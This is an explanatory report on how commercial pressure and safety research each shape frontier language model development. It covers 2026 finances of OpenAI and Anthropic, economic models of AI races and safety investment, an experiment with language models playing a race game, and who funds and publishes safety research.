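# Safety research and commercial pressure in the development of large language models

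## The question and how to tell which force won

A large language model is a neural network that developers train on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and then train further to follow instructions and do tasks. OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude run on such models. A few companies, usually called frontier developers, build the most capable models and compete for customers, staff and capital. Researchers in universities, independent institutes and the companies themselves look for ways the models could do harm, such as inventing medical facts or helping someone break into a network, and develop remedies. Some remedies also improve the product, but others would delay a launch or remove a feature that customers like.

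Does safety research or commercial pressure have more influence over the models people end up using? Their effects are hard to separate because both act on the same executives at the same time. Companies also have every reason to present commercial decisions as responsible ones, and their critics have some reason to do the reverse. Answering the question requires knowing where in a model's development a safety finding can change anything, and deciding beforehand what would count as influence.

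### From training to release

Development starts with pretraining. The developer takes a network with billions of adjustable numbers, its parameters, and a very large body of text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position in the text the network assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training procedure nudges the parameters so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability. Written out, training minimises

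−Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

where xₜ is the token at position t and the sum runs over the training text. Truth and harmlessness appear nowhere in that expression. Predicting a conspiracy theory correctly counts for as much as predicting a chemistry textbook.

The developer makes its largest decisions before pretraining begins: how big the network will be, what architecture (internal structure) it will have, and which texts to leave out. Pretraining uses a lot of expensive hardware, so a finding about size or data can change the outcome cheaply only if researchers have it before the run. Acting on it afterward may mean paying for another run.

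Post-training turns the text predictor into an assistant. Developers train the network on examples of good answers and then use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces many answers, a person or a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. If the scores come from people comparing answers, the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Scores can also come from an automatic check, such as whether a piece of code runs. Researchers can try a remedy at this stage without repeating the pretraining, which is why so many remedies change the examples or the scoring. A company that wants a likeable product can also shape the model through the examples and the scoring.

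Then the developer evaluates the model. Some evaluations are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items with a scoring rule, and companies also use the results in their advertising. In others, testers try to provoke harmful behaviour, or measure how much the model could help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Company staff run these tests, sometimes alongside third-party evaluators. After a bad result, the developer can return to post-training, add a mitigation such as a filter, postpone the release, or release the model anyway. Several developers have published safety frameworks, which are rules on which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them, partly to settle that choice in advance. The tests come at an awkward time, because the company has already spent the money on training and may well have a launch date in mind.

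Release is a matter of degree. A company can offer a model to selected customers, to everyone through its own app, or to other businesses through a programming interface (API). It can also publish the parameters of an open-weight model, which anyone can then download and run. The company can patch or withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but it cannot recall a downloaded one. Findings also continue to emerge after release, because laboratory tests miss a good deal. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model's output varies with the prompt and the setting, and that a business using the API may lack the safeguards in the developer's own app. The companies hold most of the records of what happens in these settings.

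### When an approach prevails

In this report, an approach is a way of building or releasing language models, such as a model size, training method, architecture or release rule, to which developers had a realistic alternative. An approach prevails when most leading developers use it and most users encounter it in products. A widely cited method that is never used outside the laboratory has not prevailed, nor has a pledge that companies sign but do not act on.

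Counting developers is a coarse measure. If a single company holds the most dangerous model, its decision to restrict access could matter more than the habits of all its rivals, and the count would not reflect that. But the measure suits a question about which practices win out, and it is hard to satisfy with good intentions alone.

### The money at stake in late 2026

*The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that spending on scaling AI will exceed $7 trillion over five years. Mills argues that frontier developers have to earn a profit on that investment, so they must outpace one another and keep customers from switching to open-weight models that can be cheaper to run.

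Companies have committed to much of this spending before earning the income to cover it. By April 2026, OpenAI had reportedly committed to about $600 billion of future computing, which Fortune (2026) observed makes sense only if revenue keeps roughly doubling each year. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, commentator Zvi Mowshowitz's (2026) close reading of the company's prospectus, puts Anthropic's commitments at roughly $800 billion.

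The two companies differ in their ability to pay those bills. The third-quarter results below come from Dina (2026), *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*.

| July to September 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue | $10bn | $16.96bn |
| Growth on the previous quarter | almost 50% | about 47% |
| Operating loss | $10.9bn (adjusted) | $567m |
| Adjusted operating margin | −109% | 15% |

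The revenue figures are not strictly comparable, because Anthropic includes sales made through its cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some such sales. The adjusted loss is also smaller than OpenAI's operating loss for the quarter, which Landymore (2026) gives as $13.5 billion in *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*. Even using the adjusted loss, OpenAI spent about $2.09 for every dollar it took in.

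OpenAI's growth stopped after that quarter. Its annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months before and about 20% below the company's own expectations, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Forlini (2026) relays in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut*. Doubling every year requires growth of about 6% a month, so a company that doesn't grow for two months falls about 11% behind that pace. OpenAI has $130 billion on its balance sheet, enough for nearly three years at the $45 billion it expects to burn this year, so the pressure comes from investors' expectations rather than a shortage of cash. Forlini reports that OpenAI was struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round even after lowering its target valuation, and it plans to list its shares in 2027.

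Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026, offering 980 million shares at $83 each, and ended the day worth about $1.75 trillion, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). The sale raised $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), more than any previous listing.

Revenue seems to follow new model releases closely. OpenAI reportedly told investors that growth had sped up after it launched the GPT-5.6 models, as Gizmodo noted, and insiders partly blamed the flat autumn on the poor reception of GPT-6.2. *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, credits the third-quarter recovery to competitive new models, price cuts and a push into agents that automate work. A rival's progress can add similar pressure to release models. In December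 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared an eight-week "code red" to fend off Google, as Kahn, Oreskovic and Clifford (2025) describe in *Inside OpenAI's fragile lead in the AI race*. A company in this position has strong reasons to ship early, but showing that it did so in a particular case, and cut safety work to manage it, requires separate evidence.

Early testers disliked GPT-6.2 and sales stalled, so customers did not reward the release just for being new. Competition discourages faults that buyers notice, but it is a much weaker check on faults that buyers cannot see or that harm people who never bought the product. Much safety research concerns faults of these kinds.

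Some companies have also bound themselves to consider more than profit. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the duty to balance shareholders' financial interests against those of the people its conduct affects and against the responsible development of AI. A trust whose members have no financial stake can elect a majority of the board, although a share class that the founders control carries 50.1% of the vote on most other matters. In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that being a public benefit corporation could lead some investors to value its shares less. Anthropic gave them another reason in the prospectus by warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and adding that its ability to measure how well its models are aligned might decline, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic's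 S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. Investors still bought a record amount of stock, though perhaps they would have paid more for an ordinary company.

### A test for influence

Suppose researchers recommend a practice and companies take it up. That proves little by itself, because the companies might have done the same for their own reasons. Judging a case takes four pieces of information: what researchers recommended, what customers and investors rewarded, what developers adopted, and what developers would have adopted if nobody had done the research. The influence of a piece of research is then a difference between two probabilities,

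influence = P(adoption with the research) − P(adoption without it)

with the state of the market held the same in both terms. Nobody can observe the second term, so any estimate of it has to rest on indirect evidence. Timing is the simplest kind. If developers were already moving towards the practice before the finding came out, the finding probably did not move them. It helps to look at rivals who ignored the research, and at what the adopting company gave up. The most telling evidence often comes later, when the practice becomes expensive and the company either keeps it or drops it. Statements by executives about their own motives deserve some weight, though less than a decision that cost them money.

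The test works best where researchers and the market favored opposite choices. When both favored the same choice, either could explain its adoption, and research can usually be credited with, at most, bringing the change about sooner or in a better form.

For that reason, it matters how much a company would lose by acting on a finding. Some safety research improves the product. Law firms, for example, want a model that invents fewer facts, so companies will fund work on this whether or not they care about safety. Other findings take little money or effort to act on, such as a recommendation to publish a summary of test results or to block a narrow set of requests that few paying customers make. Research can have real influence here, because companies would not have made these changes without it and have little reason to resist them. Other findings require a company to give up speed or revenue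 by holding back a model, running slower tests, or removing a feature that people enjoy. Researchers call the loss of capability, speed or revenue from making a model safer the alignment tax. The best evidence that safety research prevailed is a company accepting a large alignment tax that its rivals do not, when no law or customer required it.

A finding can change category when a developer's customers change. For example, a filter that blocks questions about viruses costs a developer almost nothing until biologists become important customers. Research can also change what customers want, as when a published test leads business buyers to ask about a risk they had not heard of. The resulting change looks commercial even though the research caused it, so we also have to ask what customers would have wanted without the research.

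Commercial interest can influence research before there is any finding to adopt or reject. Strauss and colleagues argue that companies have economic reasons not to closely study, or not to publicise, results that could hurt sales or invite regulation, and that outsiders lack the data to do the research themselves. Comparing known findings with later decisions therefore tends to understate commercial influence, because it leaves out studies that were never run.

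### The answers on offer

One answer is that the market decides. Mills reports critics who think that trillions of dollars in incentives will always outweigh proposals to slow down, and economists have put this worry into formal models of races. A second answer is that good safety practice can win in the market, because a company that customers and staff trust gains an advantage and its rivals have to copy it. This theory is called the "race to the top". A third answer is that law and institutions decide, because a costly precaution lasts only if a statute, a court or an industry-wide agreement also binds competitors. Mowshowitz interpreted Anthropic's October 2026 prospectus as taking a position close to this, that slowing frontier development is a job for the whole industry, not for one company alone.

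## What economic models say about racing and safety

The claim that trillions of dollars will always outweigh a proposal to slow down is about how companies respond to one another. Economists study such claims with games, in which each player picks the action that serves it best given what the others do. In a Nash equilibrium, no player would gain by changing its choice alone, but every player may be worse off than it could have been. The race models are arguments about incentives and were not fitted to the recorded decisions of real developers, so they cannot settle whether commercial pressure or safety concerns prevailed in a given case. They do make it easier to see what must be true for competition to reduce safety.

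### Winning by cutting corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out the model that later work keeps returning to. In it, n teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, which is how fast it could build the AI without precautions. Each team's c is a random number between 0 and a maximum μ, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The AI works as intended with probability equal to the winner's s, and otherwise causes a disaster.

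A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it regards a rival's success as being as bad as a disaster. The maximum capability μ sets how much skill matters. If μ is large, teams differ a lot in capability and skimping on precautions does little to help a team win, but if μ is small, skimping even slightly can decide who wins.

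Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. A team that trims its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than watching a rival win. On the other side, it now runs an extra risk of ε in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when s × e/μ = 1/n, which gives

s = μ/(e × n), or full safety if that number exceeds 1

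Adding rivals lowers the safety level, s, because each team becomes less likely to win. Each team therefore has less to lose from carelessness, while the value of a small advantage stays the same.

Information matters in a less obvious way. Armstrong and colleagues also solved the game for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. For μ = 2 and e = 1 their formulas give these chances of disaster:

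| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

A team that knows nothing about any team's capability, including its own, has to choose one safety level for every position it might be in. Once it learns that it is weak, it has a reason to gamble by cutting safety. If everyone's capability is public, the result depends on the gap Δ between the leader and the runner-up. The runner-up can overtake by cutting its safety to just below s − Δ, where s is the leader's level. This is worthwhile only while s − Δ is greater than (1 − e)s, the value to the runner-up of letting the leader win. The leader can therefore choose a safety level of at most Δ/e without giving the runner-up a reason to overtake, and this limit is very low in a close race.

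These patterns have exceptions. Public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge when enmity is low. When teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal, adding teams slightly reduces the risk, because a weak and therefore reckless team is less likely to come first. With e = 0.5 and μ = 4, the risk falls from 4.7% with two teams to 4.0% with five.

"Racing to the Precipice" (2013) suggested that real AI research resembled the model's case of complete ignorance, since nobody knew how hard the problem was. Public benchmarks have since given developers a fair idea of where everyone stands. In the model, that knowledge usually makes the race more dangerous.

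### A worked example

A simpler game, purely an illustration, shows the trap in a few lines of arithmetic. Each of n firms splits one unit of effort between speed, x, and safety, 1 − x. A firm wins a prize worth 1 with a probability equal to its own x divided by the sum of everyone's x. Disaster strikes with a probability equal to the average x, and then everyone gets nothing. Writing X for the sum, firm i expects

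(xᵢ/X) × (1 − X/n) = xᵢ/X − xᵢ/n

A small increase in a firm's speed raises the first term at the rate (X − xᵢ)/X² and reduces the firm's payoff through the second term at the rate 1/n. If every firm chooses the same speed x, setting these two rates equal gives x = (n − 1)/n. The chance of a safe outcome is then 1/n, which is 1/2 with two firms and 1/4 with four.

Two firms in this equilibrium expect 0.25 each. If both held their speed at 0.1, each would expect 0.45, but each could then gain by defecting. The best reply to a rival's speed y is √(2y) − y, so a firm whose rival stayed at 0.1 would raise its speed to about 0.35 and expect about 0.60. The rival's best reply to 0.35 is 0.49, and the first firm's best reply to that is almost exactly 0.50, so two rounds of replies bring the firms nearly back to the equilibrium.

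If one firm stays at 0.1 whatever its rival does, the rival settles at 0.35 instead of 0.50, and the chance of a safe outcome rises from 50% to 78%. The restraint makes everyone safer, but the restrained firm alone bears the loss. Its expected payoff is only 0.17, while its rival's is 0.60.

### Racing at a loss

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, analyse a richer game with the same trade-off. In their model, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety while competing to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental work. When the industry's resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed, and AGI is more likely to bring disaster once it arrives.

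They also find that firms expect to gain from someone achieving AGI only if the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level, firms expect to lose but race anyway. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the authors work, that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well try to win. The worked example gives the same result if a disaster also causes every firm a loss equal to the value of the prize. With four firms, each then chooses a speed of 0.375 and expects to lose 0.22. A firm that cut its speed to zero would expect to lose 0.28, because the other three would still create danger. With two firms the expected payoff is still positive, and the cutoff in this version lies between two and three firms.

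In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, giving every firm more resources always brings AGI closer, but whether it makes AGI more or less dangerous depends on which side of the cutoff the market is on. With few firms, extra resources can improve safety, so a limit on computing power could reduce safety in a concentrated industry. A firm can sometimes gain by credibly committing to a slower pace, because its rivals then slow down too, but only if they respond strongly enough. In the worked example, the response is too weak for a firm to gain by committing alone, and only a joint commitment leaves both firms better off.

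A rule that binds every competitor can be in a firm's commercial interest. This could explain why some executives ask for regulation while spending billions on the race, and it makes their requests weak evidence that safety research has persuaded their firms.

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a more pessimistic conclusion. Two players decide when to deploy, and a disaster would cost each of them the same whichever one caused it. That cost enters a player's payoff whether the player goes first or second, so it cancels when the player compares the two. A larger disaster therefore does not delay deployment and only widens the "suicide region", Tan's term for the range of conditions in which players deploy at an expected loss.

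The shared cost cancels out only if a rival will deploy regardless. If a firm can lower the total danger by slowing down, the shared cost still gives it a reason to do so. In the worked example with four firms, adding that cost cuts each firm's speed from 0.75 to 0.375. Tan also discusses a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which mutual restraint becomes stable once the cost of misaligned AGI exceeds the advantage of moving first. Players in that model choose before the race starts, while Tan's are already racing.

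### Seeing what rivals do

Teams in the model by Armstrong and colleagues choose once and cannot respond to what they observe. Information is much more useful in the model by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, where firms can respond.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that each advance their technology until they irreversibly stop. The danger comes from advancing the frontier, so a firm that stops can keep earning from what it has already built. If each firm immediately sees when the other stops, both stop by the point where continuing alone would no longer be worth the danger, because a firm that stops there knows its rival will see this and have no reason to continue. If news of stopping travels slowly enough, there are also equilibria in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain.

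The outcome also depends on how much the firms trust each other. When each firm thinks it quite likely that its rival is a fanatic that will never stop, every equilibrium ends in disaster. At moderate levels of trust, better monitoring can do harm for a while, because each firm loses less by waiting for the other to stop first.

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) includes safety research in its model. Two firms each choose a development speed from 0 to 1, while safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed g between those limits. Danger arises only when the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety knowledge, and in the simplest case it then has a constant hazard rate λ. A firm's profits grow at rate α with its own progress and shrink at rate β with its rival's.

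If both firms race, profits grow at α − β. If both keep level with safety, which is called pacing, profits grow at g(α − β) without danger. Racing together therefore adds (1 − g)(α − β) in growth and λ in risk. When λ is smaller than that gain, the firms cannot sustain pacing. If a firm's rival races no matter what, the firm's own extra speed is worth (1 − g)α. When λ exceeds (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and perpetual racing no longer is. When λ is between the two values, both racing and pacing are possible, and the outcome depends on what the firms expect of each other.

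With α = 2, β = 1 and safety advancing at half the top speed, the two thresholds are 0.5 and 1. If safety advances at nine-tenths of the top speed, they fall to 0.1 and 0.2. A firm gives up little by waiting for fast-moving safety research, so restraint holds at much lower levels of danger. Safety research can thus affect a race even if no company adopts a particular finding.

Fudenberg and Koh then assume that a firm cannot see its rival's newest models until the rival deploys them. In the middle range, where both outcomes are possible, they find that pacing survives only if the lag between developing a model and deploying it is short. If the lag is long, a firm that cheats can build a large lead before its rival can respond.

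That result seems to conflict with the finding that public information raises risk, but the two involve different kinds of information. A leader who learns that a rival is close behind is tempted to cut corners. Companies have more reason to keep an informal agreement, however, if they can quickly learn that a rival has broken it. A company that publishes benchmark scores but conceals its internal models supplies more of the first kind of information, which raises risk.

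### Putting numbers on the race

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) tries to measure how much of the speed of AI development comes from competition between labs. The model covers a takeoff period, which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each of N labs chooses what share of its computing power to devote to capability research. A fixed 5% goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers. Arriving earlier improves a lab's odds of winning a commercial prize, and a catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of every lab.

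Slowing down gives safety knowledge time to build up. Let V be the reduction in cumulative hazard from one more month of delay. A lab in the race keeps slowing until V falls to

V = N × r + κ(N − 1)π

where r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much a month's head start improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. The first term contains N because a lab counts only 1/N of the danger that its own speed adds. The second comes from taking the prize away from rivals. A rule that sets one research share for all labs removes both distortions, and the labs would then slow until V = r.

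In Gan's model, with N = 3, r = 0.25%, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, a racing lab accepts a month's delay only if the delay cuts hazard by at least about 8.3%. That is 33 times the threshold under a rule that applies to all labs.

| Three labs | Computing power for capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| No prize for speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
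| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

If the prize for speed is removed first, that closes 63 of the 69 percentage points of risk between racing and a common rule, or 91% of the gap. If labs instead first have to count all the danger their own research adds, the risk falls from 75% to 33%, and removing the prize closes only the remaining 39% of the gap. The prize's share averages 65% across the two orders. When Gan repeats the exercise with a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed, that average drops to 44%.

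The model's comparisons between policies are more informative than its percentages, because its main inputs are assumptions. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, assumes that racing labs devote half their computing power to capability research, and then picks the value of κ that produces this behaviour. Gan acknowledges that the contest's large role at the margin follows mostly from that choice. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12%, no value of κ produces the assumed race. Surveys of AI researchers report median risks of 5% to 10%, although Gan argues that the risk of a full-speed takeoff should exceed such general estimates. The labs' payoffs also exclude revenue from customers during the race, so the model omits the quarterly sales pressure that OpenAI faced in autumn 2026.

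If one lab alone adopts the research share set by the common rule, its two rivals slow from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls to 57%. This reduction is 27% of what the rule would achieve if it bound all three labs.

Gan also models the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits that six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord does not limit how fast labs develop, so in the model it does not change the race. It could still lower risk if it led labs to do more safety work. Gan tests a generous version in which every lab raises its safety share from 5% to 25%. The risk falls from 75% to 54%, but the labs also raise their capability research to 75% of computing power. With the same safety share and a common rule on speed, the risk would be about 4%.

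More productive safety research also leads labs to race faster, which cancels part of its benefit. In Gan's model, if each month of research yields 25% more knowledge, the risk would fall from 75% to 63% at the old speed, but the labs speed up and the risk settles at 66%. Across the cases Gan tries, faster racing cancels between a quarter and a third of the reduction in risk. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, by contrast, better safety research makes racing less attractive. Their firms can hold each other to a safe pace by threatening to race, whereas Gan's labs cannot make that threat because they set their research share only once.

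Gan also finds that if all labs published their capability findings immediately, they would slow to the pace they would keep under a common rule, because none could get ahead. In practice, open releases come late and leave much research private, so labs still have some reason to race.

### When buyers pay for accidents

All these models concern disasters that affect everyone. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) examines everyday errors and finds a result in the opposite direction. In its model, one provider sells access to a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it as a chatbot. If the chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency's reputation suffers or the agency pays a penalty. Both the provider and the agencies can reduce such accidents by paying for more safety training.

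An agency's cost per unit sold is

a + b/Dᵝ

where a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, b is the size of the penalty for accidents, D is the effective amount of safety data, and β describes how quickly accidents become rarer as data grows. Safety training therefore works like any other investment that lowers costs. An agency with lower costs also wins customers from its competitors. That extra business is a gain for the agency and largely a loss for the others, so each agency spends more on safety than would maximise the profits of all of them together.

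For five firms selling close substitutes (0.8 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1), the formulas imply that a firm gains about 3.7 times as much from a small cost reduction when it alone makes the reduction as when all five do. With β = 1, firms aim for a safety level about 1.9 times the one that maximises joint profits.

Tsoy claims that competing firms spend more on safety than they would if they coordinated. But adding competitors does not always raise safety spending, because more firms also mean smaller profits for each, and a firm that sells less has less reason to invest.

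The provider has a weaker incentive to invest in safety, because its safety work benefits every firm that uses the model but it recovers only part of that benefit through the access fees it negotiates. It may therefore spend too little on safety even if the only goal were to maximize the industry's profits. The agencies would collectively be willing to pay for more, but they have no way to do so because each negotiates separately.

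Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks, and the mechanism would not carry over to them. It works because a firm bears the losses from its own chatbot's errors and can sell more by preventing them. Preventing a catastrophe would protect competitors and bystanders too, so it would give the firm no competitive advantage. Everyday accidents, unlike catastrophes, also happen often enough for firms to learn how much extra training data reduces them. The main model has a single provider, so it cannot be used to determine whether competition between OpenAI and Anthropic makes either more careful.

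### People and language models in the same race

Experiments can test whether players behave as the theory expects. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had language models play a race game that Domingos and Han had earlier run with people. Two players simultaneously choose Safe or Unsafe development in each round. Safe moves a player forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. Unsafe also pays more immediately:

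| Points for this round | Rival plays Safe | Rival plays Unsafe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Player chooses Safe | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Player chooses Unsafe | 2.4 | 2.0 |

From the fifth round on, the game has a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it lasts nine rounds on average. Whoever is ahead at the end wins 100 points, and tied players share them. The winner may then lose everything, with a probability equal to a maximum risk (10%, 60% or 90%) multiplied by the share of rounds in which it chose Unsafe. The loser faces no such risk and keeps the points it earned during the rounds.

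The prize gives each player a strong incentive to choose Unsafe at least once. In a nine-round race, two players who always choose Safe get 59 points each. If one of them chooses Unsafe just once, it wins the whole prize. Even when the maximum risk is 90%, that single choice carries only a 10% risk of losing everything, and the player's expected score is about 99 points.

In theory, behaviour should shift with the risk. In a simulation where successful strategies spread through a population, the most common strategy at 10% risk is to always play Unsafe. At 60%, it is to open with Unsafe and then copy the rival, and at 90%, it is to open with Safe and then copy. In the human experiment, however, Domingos and Han found no clear difference in their planned comparison between 60% and 90%. Exploratory analyses linked later Unsafe choices to the rival's previous move, whether the player was ahead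 or behind, and the player's own first move. If that pattern holds up, early conduct in a race may matter more than a precise estimate of the danger.

Pham and colleagues tested seven language models and found no common strategy. Models with similar overall rates of Unsafe play responded differently to their opponents and to their position in the race. Races with three to five players showed no consistent effect of adding competitors. This result is weak evidence against the theory, because many of the models did not fully understand the game. On 41 comprehension questions, models could recall the rules well and still fail to track the score or miscalculate expected payoffs. Supplying the correct arithmetic changed some models' next choices.

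The game also differs from the race models in that only the winner can suffer the setback, so the setback is more like a scandal at one company than a disaster for everyone.

### The assumptions that carry the results

The gloomy conclusions depend heavily on how much the winner takes. If the two firms in the worked example split half the prize equally and competed only for the other half, each would choose a speed of 1/3, down from 1/2. In Gan's model, halving κ, so that a head start counts for less, lowers the risk from 75% to 49%, and doubling it raises the risk to 81%.

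*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) extends the model of Armstrong and colleagues with a contract under which every firm promises to donate a share of any enormous profits to good causes. This leaves less to compete for and so reduces enmity. Suppose two teams with μ = 2, e = 1 and public capabilities each pledge half the prize to causes whose funding they regard as 40% as bad as a disaster. Effective enmity then falls to 0.625, and the risk of disaster falls from 42% to 28%. Bova and colleagues find that firms would often want to sign such a contract, especially when the competition is dangerous, as long as it takes effect only once all have signed.

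The AI market in 2026 does not look winner-take-all, since Anthropic and OpenAI both earn billions of dollars a quarter and customers can switch when a better model comes out. But models of AGI races concern a later prize, which would go to whoever first builds AI that can speed up its own development. These models offer no evidence on whether that prize exists or how much of it the first firm would keep, so both questions remain matters of judgment.

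The other assumption is that safety slows a firm down. Armstrong and colleagues subtract safety from capability, and Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues have firms divide the same resources between the two. In Tsoy's model, by contrast, extra safety training costs firms money but never makes their product less useful.

Suppose, in the worked example, that effort spent on safety also wins customers, at a fraction θ of the rate that speed does. With two firms and θ = 0.25, the equilibrium speed falls from 0.5 to 0.33. At θ = 0.5 it falls to zero, and neither firm takes any risk, even without regulation or appeals to conscience. With four firms, θ has to reach 0.75 for the same result. Training a model to invent fewer facts may well meet that threshold because buyers notice the difference, but a month's delay to test whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon probably does not.

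## Who does safety research, who pays for it and what it measures

Customers can reward a company for fixing faults they notice. Researchers have to look for the other faults, measure them and tell people outside the company. Whether they do depends on who employs them, what helps their careers, and which models and records they can access.

### Three kinds of employer

University researchers advance by publishing papers that others cite. They can choose a topic that embarrasses a company, and tenure protects some of them when they do. Their main handicap is a lack of equipment and access. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Chesterman and Loy, 2026) describes how AI research has shifted from universities to private laboratories, which have more data, computing power and engineering talent. Universities increasingly struggle to examine or reproduce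 proprietary models. Chesterman and Loy advise universities to stop competing at the frontier and concentrate on judging the quality of research.

Developers' records of how people use their models are even harder to obtain. According to Strauss and colleagues, when companies do partner with academics, they typically restrict access tightly and require company approval before publication.

Safety researchers at a developer can study a model before its release and help change it. But the developer also controls their salaries, their computing power and what they may publish, and it pays them partly in shares. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop: Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* that Anthropic's staff must stay six months before any shares vest. A researcher who recommends delaying a profitable release may therefore be arguing against their own financial interest.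 Researchers can also lose their jobs, as the two leaders of Google's ethical AI team did in 2020 and 2021.

Independent institutes rely on donations, government grants or fees, and those that test companies' models need the companies to give them access. Governments have begun to offer large sums. Canada and Germany gave CAN$300 million to LawZero, a Montreal non-profit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded in 2025, according to AFP's *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026). LawZero is spending the money on building a safer kind of AI, so the grant does little for institutes that inspect models already on sale.

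| | University | Developer | Independent institute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What helps a career | Papers and citations | Work the company values | Reports that people use, and repeat access |
| Source of money | University budgets and grants | The developer | Foundations, governments or developers' fees |
| Models and usage data | Mostly public versions, few usage records | Internal versions and extensive records | Whatever the developer allows |
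| Who controls publication | The researchers, except in some partnerships | The developer | Depends on the contract |

### Counting the papers

To measure what these arrangements produce, Strauss and colleagues collected papers from January 2020 to March 2025 by researchers at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities (Berkeley, Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford and the University of Washington). They searched OpenAlex, an open database of research, for titles and abstracts containing terms such as "language model" or "GPT". OpenAlex had no papers from Anthropic, so they also gathered research from Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites.

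The team collected 9,439 papers on generative AI, then used a keyword search and a check with one of OpenAI's language models to narrow them to 1,178 on safety and reliability. A model then sorted these into eight categories, including alignment (making models behave as people intend), testing, and ethics and bias. The team divided credit for joint papers by authorship. If two of a paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, the company got credit for half a paper and half of its citations.

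| All generative AI research, split by authorship | Citations per paper | Papers | Citations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Six universities | 22 | 3,578 | 78,858 |
| Five companies | 78 | 1,527 | 119,845 |
| OpenAI | 278 | 64 | 17,709 |
| Meta | 196 | 64 | 12,584 |
| Anthropic | 131 | 62 | 8,127 |
| Google DeepMind | 72 | 969 | 69,453 |
| Microsoft | 32 | 369 | 11,973 |

Safety and reliability work made up about 17% of the companies' papers and 12% of the universities', though the universities produced more such papers overall (438 to 255). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received far more citations for safety research than any of the six universities. Most of the companies' citations were for work on alignment and testing, which largely concerns models before release. Research on ethics and bias was much more prominent at the universities.

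Missing citations to a single paper can change such totals substantially. The database lacked citations to OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, which described the company's use of RLHF. That paper had about 13,000 citations, more than all of Anthropic's research combined, and including them would raise OpenAI's total by 73%.

Citations show whose work other researchers use, extend or dispute. They also influence a field's agenda, because students learn widely cited methods and rivals try to beat them. But researchers also cite a company's paper because it describes a product they want to test, and a company that publishes only its most striking results will have a high average number of citations per paper. Strauss and colleagues found that company papers had roughly 4.5 times the odds of reaching the most-cited 1%, even after allowing for topic, but their calculation cannot separate the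 quality of the work from the fame of the employer.

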